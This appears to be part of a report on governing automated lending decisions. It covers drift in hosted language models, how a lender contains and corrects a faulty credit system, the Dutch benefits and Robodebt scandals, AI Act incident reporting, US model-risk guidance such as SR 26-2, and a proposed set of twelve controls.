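Suppliers usually offer two kinds of model name. An alias is a general name that the supplier can point to a newer model. A pinned name, which often contains a date, is supposed to identify one fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. All nine suppliers they surveyed offered dated or versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which version each alias currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety tests.

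A model's behaviour can change greatly while its alias stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Even pinning a model to a dated version doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, keeping the pitch the same but varying the founder's name and university. Facchini sent the same 5,400 requests to a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again in September 2026. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. French names had an advantage of 0.30 over White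 American names in 2025 and none in 2026.

The nine effects that Facchini measured had changed significantly as a group (*p* = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test. This is good evidence that the overall pattern of bias changed, but weak evidence about any particular bias. Repeating the second round five weeks later gave similar results, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole difference. However, Facchini's software didn't record which model the supplier reported using in 2025. The lender should record this for every request.

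Suppliers acknowledge some possible causes. Facchini found that OpenAI changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can affect a model's output. In July 2026 Anthropic added a new safety filter to Claude Fable 5 without changing the model itself. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found a change in a pinned model between June and August. One part of the bias it measured had halved while a related part stayed exactly the same, so a single summary figure might not have shown the change.

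Replacing a retired model can change the form of a bias as well as its size. Facchini compared a DeepSeek model with its successor a year later and found that the gap in funding rates between elite and other founders had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points. But among founders who got funding, the gap in the amount received had fallen from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

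Customers may have little time to test a replacement. Facchini tested four models in 2025. By the following September, suppliers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service used in the study. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the fourth in January 2027, giving three months' notice although its stated policy was six. Mistral also gave three months instead of six. None of the contracts that Facchini examined guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

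If the lender uses a hosted model to read bank statements, it should use a pinned name and run a fixed set of test statements every week to look for changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends treating hosted models like any other software component, with automatic tests that block an update until someone has reviewed it. A company can only block an update if the supplier lets it choose when to switch, so the lender still needs the weekly tests to detect changes the supplier makes without changing the pinned name.

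These tests have to allow for a language model giving different answers to the same question. In 2023 data from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, the same version gave a different answer when asked again as often as 7% of the time. At that rate, the lender should expect three or four different answers in a set of 50 even if nothing has changed. Eight or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so eight would be a reasonable threshold for investigating. The lender should measure the normal rate for its own model and task before it sets the threshold.

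The lender may be unable to reproduce an old decision exactly, especially after the supplier has retired the model, so it should store the model's full output, such as the income extracted from the statement. The lender can then reproduce every later step from that output, and a person can check the output against the statement.

The most reliable way to control updates is to run a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are publicly available. The lender can keep a copy on its own computers, take the copy's fingerprint and decide when to replace it. Some hosting companies offer part of this control. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate identifies each version by a fingerprint of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a customer can confirm that it is still using the version it tested.

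## Correcting wrong decisions and withdrawing a model

An alarm for zero incomes would have caught the fault on the first day that blank incomes arrived as zeros, but suppose the lender never set one. Two months later, a refused applicant complains that her letter gave low income as the main reason, although she earns $52,000 a year. The lender now has to prevent further harm and repair the harm already done.

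### Confirming the fault and judging its severity

An engineer opens an applicant's stored record and finds an income of zero. One such record could be a typing error, so he counts how many appear each day. There were almost none until two months ago, and there have been about 19 a day since. This is enough to confirm a fault, although nobody knows the cause yet. If the team waits to find the cause before acting, it will keep refusing people in the meantime.

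The lender can judge how serious the fault is by the criteria it used to rate the system's risk, such as the number of people harmed and whether it can undo the harm. This fault denies about 14 applicants a day an approval they should have had. Group B submits a fifth of the applications but accounts for 42% of the lost approvals. The lender can still offer most of these people a loan, so the fault is serious but largely reversible. Wrongly taking money from people is usually worse, because they may have to sell a car before anyone hears their appeal. An organisation that collects debts should suspend collection as soon as it has a credible doubt about the debts.

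The more an action costs, the surer the lender must be that the fault is real before taking it. Suppose the fault costs applicants and the lender a combined $500 per lost approval, or $7,000 a day, and an hour of review costs $40. Sending 19 applications a day to reviewers costs about $190, so it is worthwhile even if the chance that the fault is real is only 3%. If stopping all decisions cost $50 for each of the 333 applications delayed every day, it would cost nearly $17,000 a day, which is too much for this fault even if the lender were certain of it.

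### Ways to contain the harm

| Response | Effect on the zero incomes | Effect on fairness | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier model | None, because the old model gets the same zeros | Helps only if the new model caused the gap | A few hours |
| Lower the cut-off | Little, because other people get the approvals | Changes both error rates in each group | A few hours |
| Switch to simple rules | Stops the harm if the rules ignore income | May create a new gap between groups | Little, if the rules are ready |
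| Have people decide the affected cases | Stops the harm | Depends on the reviewers, but for few cases | 140 hours a month |
| Have people decide every case | Stops the harm | Depends on the reviewers, for everyone | 2,500 hours a month |
| Stop all decisions | Stops new refusals | Hurts most those who can't borrow elsewhere | A growing backlog |

If the lender lowered the cut-off to bring approvals back up to 7,740, the monthly figures could look normal again, but the 430 extra loans would go to people the model rates as riskier, and the lender would still refuse nearly everyone with a zero. A new cut-off makes more sense when a change in the economy has shifted everybody's scores.

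The lender needs to test its emergency rules before it has to use them, because a simple rule can do more harm than the faulty system it replaces. The lender might choose a rule that is quick and easy to explain, such as approving anyone with low debts and no missed payment in the last two years. Suppose this rule approved 70% of good payers in group A, 60% in group B, and 20% of defaulters in both. It would refuse 2,520 good payers a month, more than twice the roughly 1,180 that the faulty system refuses. The selection-rate ratio would be 0.83, below the lender's limit.

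The lender has too few reviewers to go back to human decisions, an option many organisations assume they always have. Reviewing 10,000 applications a month at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or 20 full-time reviewers if each spends 125 hours a month on files. Its present team spends about 178 hours a month on referrals and appeals. In that time, it could give all 10,000 applications about a minute each, or decide about 700 properly and leave 9,300 waiting. With that backlog, the lender would soon miss the 30-day limit for notifying US applicants.

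Reviewing only the 560 affected applications a month takes 140 hours, which the team could manage with overtime. The lender should do this until the supplier corrects the feed.

### Switching off sepsis alerts

Sometimes nobody on site can repair a model. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated a widely used commercial model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the model's false alerts to changes in the patients during the pandemic.

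Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the same model's alerts at 24 US hospitals in the three weeks before and after their first COVID-19 cases. Daily alerts rose by 43% although patient numbers fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The study doesn't establish how many of the extra alerts were false, since COVID-19 patients were often dangerously ill. But staff had to deal with every alert when they were busiest.

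Switching off the model also removed its correct warnings. The hospital could accept this because nurses and doctors were still examining the patients. But a lender that has dismissed its underwriters has nobody to assess loan applications if it switches off its model.

Davis and colleagues point out that licences may forbid a hospital from recalibrating or retraining a commercial model, which leaves it few options other than pausing the model. They also found little guidance on when a loss of fairness justifies a pause. Users need to know that a model has been paused and what to use instead. They may also notice a failure before monitoring detects it. A lender that buys its model should negotiate the right to pause and adjust the model before it signs the contract.

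### Deciding the cases again

Once the lender has contained the fault, it looks for the cause. The engineers should copy the logs and the faulty data before they change anything, because a repair can destroy the evidence. They also need to ask why the fault lasted two months, so that the lender both repairs the feed and adds the missing alarm.

The lender can use its lineage records to list everyone affected. If it relied on complaints instead, and 5% of refused applicants appealed, it would hear from only 56 of the 1,120 people it refused because their income was recorded as zero. Engineers can replace each zero with a blank and rerun each application through the model and rules in force when it was decided. About 860 of these people should have got a loan. The other 260 would have been refused anyway, but they need a new letter because the first one gave a false reason. The lender should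 also correct the records before using them to train another model.

An applicant's finances may have changed since the refusal, perhaps because of it. The lender should not count a missed payment against her if its own mistake caused it. But the lender still has to check that she can afford the loan now, because a loan she can't repay would harm her again.

Some of the 860 will have borrowed elsewhere. A three-year loan of $10,000 costs about $1,060 more at 18% interest than at 12%. If a quarter of the 860 took such a loan at 18%, the extra interest would total about $230,000. Refinancing these loans on the original terms would prevent most of that loss. The lender could calculate the rest itself and refund it without asking people for proof.

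The system should return to normal use only after engineers have fixed the feed, rerun the affected cases and repeated every release test that the fault could have affected. Someone outside the team that made the repair should approve the return. The lender can restart the system before compensating everyone, provided it has a dated plan for doing so and enough staff to carry it out. Davis and colleagues note that an on-screen banner may not be enough to explain a paused model's return, because users have learned to distrust the model.

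### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities' risk model selected childcare benefit claims for checking, partly by nationality, but much of the harm came from how officials then reclaimed benefits. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, describes an "all or nothing" approach in which officials could reclaim a whole year's benefit if a parent had missed a signature or failed to pay part of her own contribution, even though she had already spent the money on childcare. Parents on the lowest incomes received the largest benefits, so they generally owed the most.

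Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents linked to a suspected childcare provider, without first assessing each family. They assumed, without data, that 80% of the parents were in the wrong. Between 2012 and 2019 they labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. These people could not get a repayment plan based on their income and had to repay everything in 24 instalments. A later check of a random sample found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020.

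The government received many warnings. In 2009 its lawyer advised that officials could reclaim a smaller amount and should judge each case on its merits. The National Ombudsman had criticised the harsh fraud policy in several reports since 2010, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023). In March 2017 a legal specialist inside the benefits office recommended compensating the families in one large case. The office's managers rejected the advice, and nobody passed it to the responsible minister.

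People inside the government had several reasons not to stop. One ministry administered the benefit and another set the policy, and each expected the other to act. Ministers saw reports about targets and volumes, assumed the complaints they heard were isolated cases, and often left office without passing on what they knew. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing approach, so officials believed they needed a new law to end it. The benefits office also had a financial incentive, because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup it every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that such arrangements encouraged officials to look for fraud even where none existed.

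By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The scheme pays damages of 25% of the amount a parent lost, plus €500 for each half-year the problem lasted. Every victim receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400.

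Repair has cost far more than these payments. According to the government's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), total spending had reached €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, including about €1.7 billion for the main compensation. The total may reach €11.6 billion. A quick first check failed to recognise 14,805 parents, about a third of all recognised victims, whom a fuller assessment later accepted. Courts set the agency 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it missed 14,083.

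The government aimed to finish financial redress by the end of 2027. In October 2026 Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the government would probably miss this target and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. A fast check should therefore be used to approve clear cases, but never to reject people without a fuller look at their files.

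### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was a rule-based calculation and involved no machine learning. Australian welfare recipients report their income every fortnight, while the tax office holds yearly totals. As Information Age explains, the system divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight. If this exceeded what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

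If a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half, she earns $26,000 that year. The system averages this to $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the system calculates a debt of $6,500, even though she reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The method works only for people with a steady income, and many people claim benefits because their income is unsteady.

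Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Information Age puts the number of people who received debt notices at 526,000. The royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

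Government lawyers questioned the method's legality in 2014, before the scheme began. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes. Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, and several oversight agencies held inquiries, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each tribunal ruling settled only one person's debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, so the next person had to challenge the method from the beginning.

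The scheme had entered the budget as a savings measure, which made it risky for anyone inside to question it. In the preface reprinted by Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes found it "remarkable how little interest" there had been in whether the scheme was legal, and criticised the lengths officials went to to deliver the savings ministers wanted. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft.

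According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than the unlawful debts themselves. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that planned laws would exempt about 125,000 people's compensation from tax and income tests. Without the exemption, compensation for a wrongful debt could reduce someone's benefits.

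Robodebt's formula was itself wrong, so retraining and better data would not have fixed the scheme. A machine learning model could still fail in many of the same ways, by repeating one mistake thousands of times and leaving people to prove their innocence with payslips they no longer have. Anyone could check Robodebt's arithmetic with a calculator, yet the scheme lasted more than four years. A system that can be explained can therefore go on doing harm if nobody acts on what the explanation reveals. A lender's incident procedure should also cover its business rules, not only its model.

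### Reporting serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities that supervise the market. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category is the most relevant to lending. A model that unlawfully refused people loans because of their ethnicity would probably qualify, but a broken data feed that delayed a few loans might not.

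According to the law firm Jones Walker (2025), a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the authorities.

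The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty partly as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. For example, an authority that receives reports of odd refusals from 20 lenders could trace them all to one vendor, while each lender might see only a handful.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date. But the duty applies only to high-risk systems, so the lender probably has no duty to report under Article 73 before the postponed high-risk rules take effect on December 2, 2027. It may have to report sooner under other laws, for instance if the fault also exposed personal data.

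### Who can stop the system

Stopping a model causes immediate, visible problems, such as a backlog and lost sales. The people who benefit are mostly strangers who never learn that the system would have wronged them. Everyone knows who raised a false alarm, but someone who fails to act on a real one can blame the supplier, the previous manager or the lack of proof.

Admitting a fault can also create a liability. In the Dutch case, fear of setting a costly precedent delayed compensation. In the summer of 2019 the responsible minister learned that the problem extended beyond one group of parents, but he let forced debt collection continue until parliament insisted in November that it stop.

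The lender should make small, reversible stops easy. Any reviewer or engineer on duty should be able to hold a set of suspicious cases for a day without asking permission, and nobody should penalise them for an honest false alarm. The model's owner, or a named deputy if the owner is unavailable, should be able to suspend the whole system. Sales managers can advise on the cost but shouldn't have a veto.

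Restarting a model should be harder than stopping it, and should require approval from both the owner and someone outside the owner's team who is free to disagree. The Dutch benefits office had a legal adviser who was supposed to check that it applied the law correctly, but the adviser lacked the independence to do so. If the lender decides to keep a system running despite a confirmed fault, it should treat this like an exception at release, but one that expires within days. The lender must then reconsider the decision at each renewal, so the warning isn't forgotten when a manager leaves.

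The AI Act will support some of this. Its oversight rules call for a stop button or a similar way to interrupt a high-risk system safely. Deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A stop button is of little use if staff don't know how to work without the system. The lender could practise by switching the model off for half a day each year. Staff would then assess about 170 applications themselves, which would take about 42 hours of their combined time.

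## Building a control framework

Any of the checks described so far can lapse. The engineer who set the alarm for zero incomes might change jobs, the person who tests 50 old decisions might fall behind, or a new manager might cancel the day when staff practice working without the model because it slows sales. A control framework keeps these checks going and shows someone when one has stopped.

A control framework is made up of controls. Each control is a defined check or action that prevents, detects or corrects a failure, and each has an owner and a record. A written policy is not enough. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* gives the example of a bank that forbids unapproved AI tools. The ban is only an instruction until the bank has evidence that staff obey it and a set consequence if they don't.

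### What the framework contains

The lender starts with an inventory of everything that can affect a decision, including rules, spreadsheets and bought-in scores. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, recommends recording each system's purpose and the people it affects, so that one inventory can be used under the laws of several countries.

Next, the lender puts each system in a risk tier, using the criteria it applied before release. A high-tier system needs full release tests and an independent check of every significant change. A low-tier system, such as the model that sorts the post, needs only an owner and a yearly check of whether its use has changed. That model would move to a higher tier if the lender began using it to decide which complaints to answer first.

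Each control needs one named owner, so that there is one person to call when it fails, even at night. It also needs evidence that someone else can inspect later. The lender needs people who are free to challenge the owners, and reports that reach somebody able to act on them. In the Dutch benefits scandal, ministers received reports on targets and volumes but learned little from them about the families. The lender's monthly report should start with the estimated number of good payers it refused in each group, followed by the controls that failed and how many days each failure has been open. At least one reader should have the power to delay a release or pay for a repair.

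### Who builds, who checks and who audits

Banks usually divide this work into three "lines of defence". *Beyond Explainability* (Burt, Shirrell and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea to machine learning. The first line builds and tests the model, the second checks the technical work and the legal analysis, and the third reviews everything at least every six months. At the lender, the model's developers and its owner are the first line, a validator and a compliance lawyer are the second, and internal audit is the third.

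Burt and colleagues suggest that validators should also build models on other projects to keep their skills current. But two people who check each other's models may go easy on each other, so the lender should vary the pairs. They also warn that executive boards slow work down when they approve each model individually, and would do better to design the process and check that staff follow it. That makes sense for a company with hundreds of models, but this lender has one important model and a few releases a year, so a committee could review each release.

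The second line's work is what US bank regulators call "effective challenge". The people doing it need enough expertise to find a problem, enough independence to report it, and enough standing to get something changed. The legal specialist who recommended compensating Dutch families in 2017 had the expertise, but her managers could reject the advice.

One way to judge a validator's standing is to ask when she last stopped or changed a release. If a tenth of new versions have a fault serious enough to stop their release, the chance that 20 in a row have none is only 12%. A validator who has approved 20 in a row without a change has therefore either been lucky or not challenged them much, and it would be worth finding out which.

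A small lender may have only three or four people who understand the model. It can hire an outside validator, as long as someone inside understands the findings and is responsible for acting on them.

### The US bank guidance of April 2026

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7, the main framework for models in US banks for the next 15 years. The American Banker article traces it to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on models that badly underestimated losses and that few people had challenged. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the FDIC replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

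The new guidance is based on materiality, which combines a model's exposure (how much business depends on it) with its purpose. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes that could make it material. A material model warrants more rigorous testing. Validators examine whether its design makes sense, compare its predictions with real outcomes, and check that it still works as conditions change. They normally finish the first validation before the bank uses the model. If the bank needs the model sooner, it should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

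Under SR 26-2, internal audit assesses whether validators are doing their work rigorously and generally doesn't repeat it. CRA expects auditors to spend less time retesting models and more time asking whether validators can force a model to be fixed.

None of this guidance is enforceable. The agencies state that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, although a bank can still face action for breaking the law or for unsafe practices. A separate OCC rule bars the agency's examiners from citing a bank for violating any guidance but lets them point to guidance as an example of good practice, so banks should still expect questions. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that examiners have begun to ask about AI in routine examinations.

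SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If the hypothetical lender is a bank and its average loan is $10,000, repaid over three years, it has about $1.5 billion outstanding, a twentieth of that threshold. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that depends heavily on complex models, as this one does.

The agencies also left out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks, because both are changing quickly. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to December 2, includes no such request. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) argues that banks must manage the risks of these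 tools with or without guidance. A footnote to SR 26-2 supports this by leaving banks to decide what controls the tools need.

In November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners. It covers "super intelligence", the OCC's new term for AI following a recent executive order. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. A small state-chartered lender would benefit from reading the state material first.

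### Harm to applicants that costs the bank nothing

SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". CRA notes that the older SR 11-7 also counted poor strategic decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. According to its list of bulletins, the OCC announced a final rule against regulators' use of reputation risk ten days before the new guidance, which may explain part of the change. The older definition was also about harm to the bank, but it gave managers one more reason to care about a model that treated customers badly.

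A model can hurt applicants without costing the lender anything. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default costs it $4,000, so it breaks even on people with an 80% chance of repaying. A new version of the model rejects 120 more people a month in group B, of whom 96 would have repaid and 24 would have defaulted. The lender gives up $96,000 in earnings but avoids $96,000 in losses, so its profit is unchanged. However, the true positive rate in group B falls from 90% to 83.6%, and the selection-rate ratio falls to 0.88. Both figures breach the lender's limits, but the lender would miss this if it reviewed only the financial consequences.

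Unfair lending creates a financial risk for banks only if someone can detect it and has the power to act. CRA makes the common argument that it becomes a financial problem once somebody sues, but also advises banks to weigh non-financial consequences. Since the CFPB dropped disparate impact, unintentional discrimination has cost lenders less in federal enforcement, though states such as Massachusetts still apply some pressure.

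The definition of a model covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on such theories.

| The lender's inventory | Risk tier | Within SR 26-2? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit model | High | Yes |
| Credit bureau's score | High | Yes, as a supplier's model |
| Rule that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy | High | No, it is a fixed rule |
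| Spreadsheet that converts yearly income to monthly | High | No, it is simple arithmetic |
| Language model that reads bank statements | High | No, it is generative AI |
| Model that sorts the post | Low | Probably |

SR 26-2 does not cover three of the five high-tier systems. It also does not cover the kinds of system behind two failures described earlier, Robodebt's income averaging and Earnest's alleged green-card rule. A lender that used the guidance to decide what to put in its inventory would miss both kinds.

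Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has criticised the OCC's November framework on similar grounds. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the framework doesn't address the risk of a model refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason, and that the OCC ignored the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk. The second complaint seems overstated, because Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a passage on boards and accountable executives, although it covers only what a bank "may" arrange.

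### How the other frameworks compare

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in 2024. The framework has four functions. "Govern" assigns responsibility, "map" describes the system and who it affects, "measure" tests it, and "manage" deals with the risks found. The framework covers harm to people as well as to organisations, so the 120 refusals in the example would matter under it. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from it, so a lender that relies on the framework should record which version it used.

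ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI. An outside body can certify that the organisation has a policy, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate covers the management system, so a lender could hold one while its credit model treats one group of applicants unfairly, because the standard leaves the organisation to choose its own fairness limits.

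The EU's AI Act is the only one of these frameworks that is itself a law. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep identifying and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. Article 17 requires a written quality management system covering areas such as testing, data, system changes and accountability. A bank can meet much of Article 17 through the internal governance rules it already follows under EU financial law, but it must still meet the Act's own requirements for risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting.

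The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Institutions would have a year to adapt once the guidelines are final. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions and, unlike SR 26-2, would cover generative AI and agents. CRA describes Singapore's approach as built on inventories, materiality, fairness and explainability. A lender in Singapore should check whether the authority has issued the final text.

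| Framework | Who must follow it | Fairness and explanation | Human intervention | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Nobody, though large US banks are expected to find it useful | Doesn't address fairness; treats interpretability as one way to validate a model | No specific duty | More checks when a model changes often or gets a new use |
| NIST | Nobody | Goals, without set limits | Oversight, appeal and override | Part of the monitoring plan |
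| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose it | Assessment of effects on people; own limits | The organisation decides where it is needed | Planned and recorded |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, once its rules apply | Bias checks on data; a right to explanation | Required in design and in use | New assessment after a substantial modification |
| Singapore proposal | No legal penalty, but the supervisor considers it | Controls for both | Expected | Expected |

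Other countries define models more broadly than the US agencies do. CRA reports that Canada's bank supervisor defines a model as essentially any algorithm that turns data into an output, a definition that would probably include the bankruptcy rule. The UK's five principles, in effect since May 2024, also bring AI within model risk management.

A lender that operates in several places could follow CRA's suggestion and apply the strictest requirement wherever rules overlap. For this lender, that usually means following the AI Act's duties on records and human oversight, and keeping a model inventory as broad as Canadian rules require.

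### Flexible principles or fixed requirements

The first argument for flexible principles is that models differ. A rule strict enough for a credit model would waste effort on one that forecasts a branch's cash needs. Banks also tend to treat guidance as a checklist. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that its old guidance did not require community banks to validate every model each year. Rules can also go out of date. According to the American Banker article, SR 11-7 was written for traditional statistical models, fitted language models badly and slowed careful uses of them. In a news release of the same day, the OCC presents the new guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden (OCC (2026)).

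Critics worry that flexibility lets a bank choose the standard others judge it by. Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies that left agentic AI out of their guidance. According to the American Banker article, regulators were right to drop a framework that didn't fit, but having nothing to replace it is dangerous.

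The disagreement depends largely on who is harmed by a mistake. Flexible principles work well when the model approves too many people who default, because the lender loses money and has a strong reason to find out why. If the model refuses people who would have repaid, most of the harm falls on the applicants, who seldom know about the mistake. A lender free to scale its controls by financial materiality will reduce the controls on wrongful refusals first.

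Fixed requirements also have flaws. The four-fifths rule can pass an unfair model and fail a fair one, and a lender that must meet it may stop looking at anything else. The US rule on refusal notices takes a better approach, requiring specific and accurate reasons but letting lenders choose how to produce them. Laws on human review and record-keeping could do the same. For example, a law could require lenders to show that their reviewers catch errors, but let each lender decide how to organize the review.

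### From a hundred risks to twelve controls

QuantumBlack, a data analytics firm, made an early attempt to turn such principles into daily practice. *Operationalizing Risk Management for Machine Learning* (Ahmed, Colclough and First, 2019) described the firm's internal web tool, which divided modelling into more than 125 tasks and attached about 75 risks to them. *Building Fair and Transparent Machine Learning via Operationalized Risk Management* (Ahmed, Colclough and First, 2019), a second workshop paper from the same year, reported that the library had grown to more than 100 risks.

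A developer choosing features, for example, would see a warning that dropping features that predict well only for a minority can make the model less accurate for that group. Each risk came with advice on how to check whether it applied, how to reduce it and whom to tell, along with stories from past projects. The firm chose this design because its staff found that checklists were tedious and came too late to be useful, after they had built the model.

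Ahmed and colleagues acknowledged that the library would never be complete, and they reported no measurements of whether it made models fairer. Its timing is still worth copying, because developers can act on a warning most easily while they are still building the model. But a list of risks for developers doesn't make anyone responsible once the model is live. A small lender also can't run 100 controls well, and is better off running about a dozen and knowing when one has stopped working.

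| Control | Risk | Trigger | Owner | Evidence | Sign that the control is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release tests | An unfair version goes live | Every new version | Model owner | Signed results against limits set in advance | Limits move after the results arrive |
| Data checks | Faulty inputs cause refusals | Each day's applications | Head of data engineering | Alarm log | Planted faults set off no alarm |
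| Group monitoring | Fairness drifts | Every decision | Monitoring analyst | Figures for each group, with the smallest detectable gap | Small groups disappear from reports |
| Random approvals | Wrong refusals stay hidden | 5% of refusals | Credit analyst | List of people drawn, and their repayments | Staff skip the riskiest people drawn |
| Letter checks | Applicants get false reasons | 200 refusals a month | Compliance officer | Letters matched with recalculated reasons | The same error returns |
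| Referral to a reviewer | The model misses something important | Contradictory data or a score near the cut-off | Head of underwriting | Log of what the reviewer saw and why she decided | Reviews take seconds |
| Planted test cases | Reviewers miss errors or create them | 25 planted errors a month | Validator | Catch rate and false alarm rate | Reviewers recognise the test files |
| Appeals | A wrong refusal stands | Any applicant's request | Appeals manager | New evidence, outcome and time taken | One group hardly ever appeals |
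| Change approval | An untested combination goes live | Any change that can affect a decision | Model owner | Old and new versions compared on the same cases | Most changes count as emergencies |
| Rebuilding old decisions | Nobody can account for a refusal | 50 decisions a quarter | Validator | Rebuilt scores and reasons | The tester has to ask an engineer |
| Stopping the system | A known fault goes on harming people | Any credible fault | Model owner or deputy | Time from alarm to stop | Managers postpone the practice day |
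| Supplier checks | A supplier changes its product unannounced | Weekly test set | Supplier manager | Results and version names | Customers notice a change first |

Lenders most often leave out the last column. An empty alarm log can mean either that the data are clean or that the alarm is broken, so the lender has to introduce a fault on purpose now and then to test the alarm.

Several controls can also fail together if they share an assumption. If two independent checks each catch 80% of faults, only 4% get past both. But when missing incomes arrived as zeros, four separate data checks all missed the fault because each accepted zero as a valid value. SR 26-2 recommends looking at such shared assumptions across models, and the same review is useful for controls. Each year, the validator could take a past fault and list which controls would have caught it and why.

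The human work in these controls is fairly cheap, at about $1 per application, not counting engineers' time. It takes roughly 244 hours a month at $40 an hour: 150 for referrals, 28 for appeals, 33 for checking 200 letters at ten minutes each, about 25 for the test cases and about eight for the rebuilt decisions.

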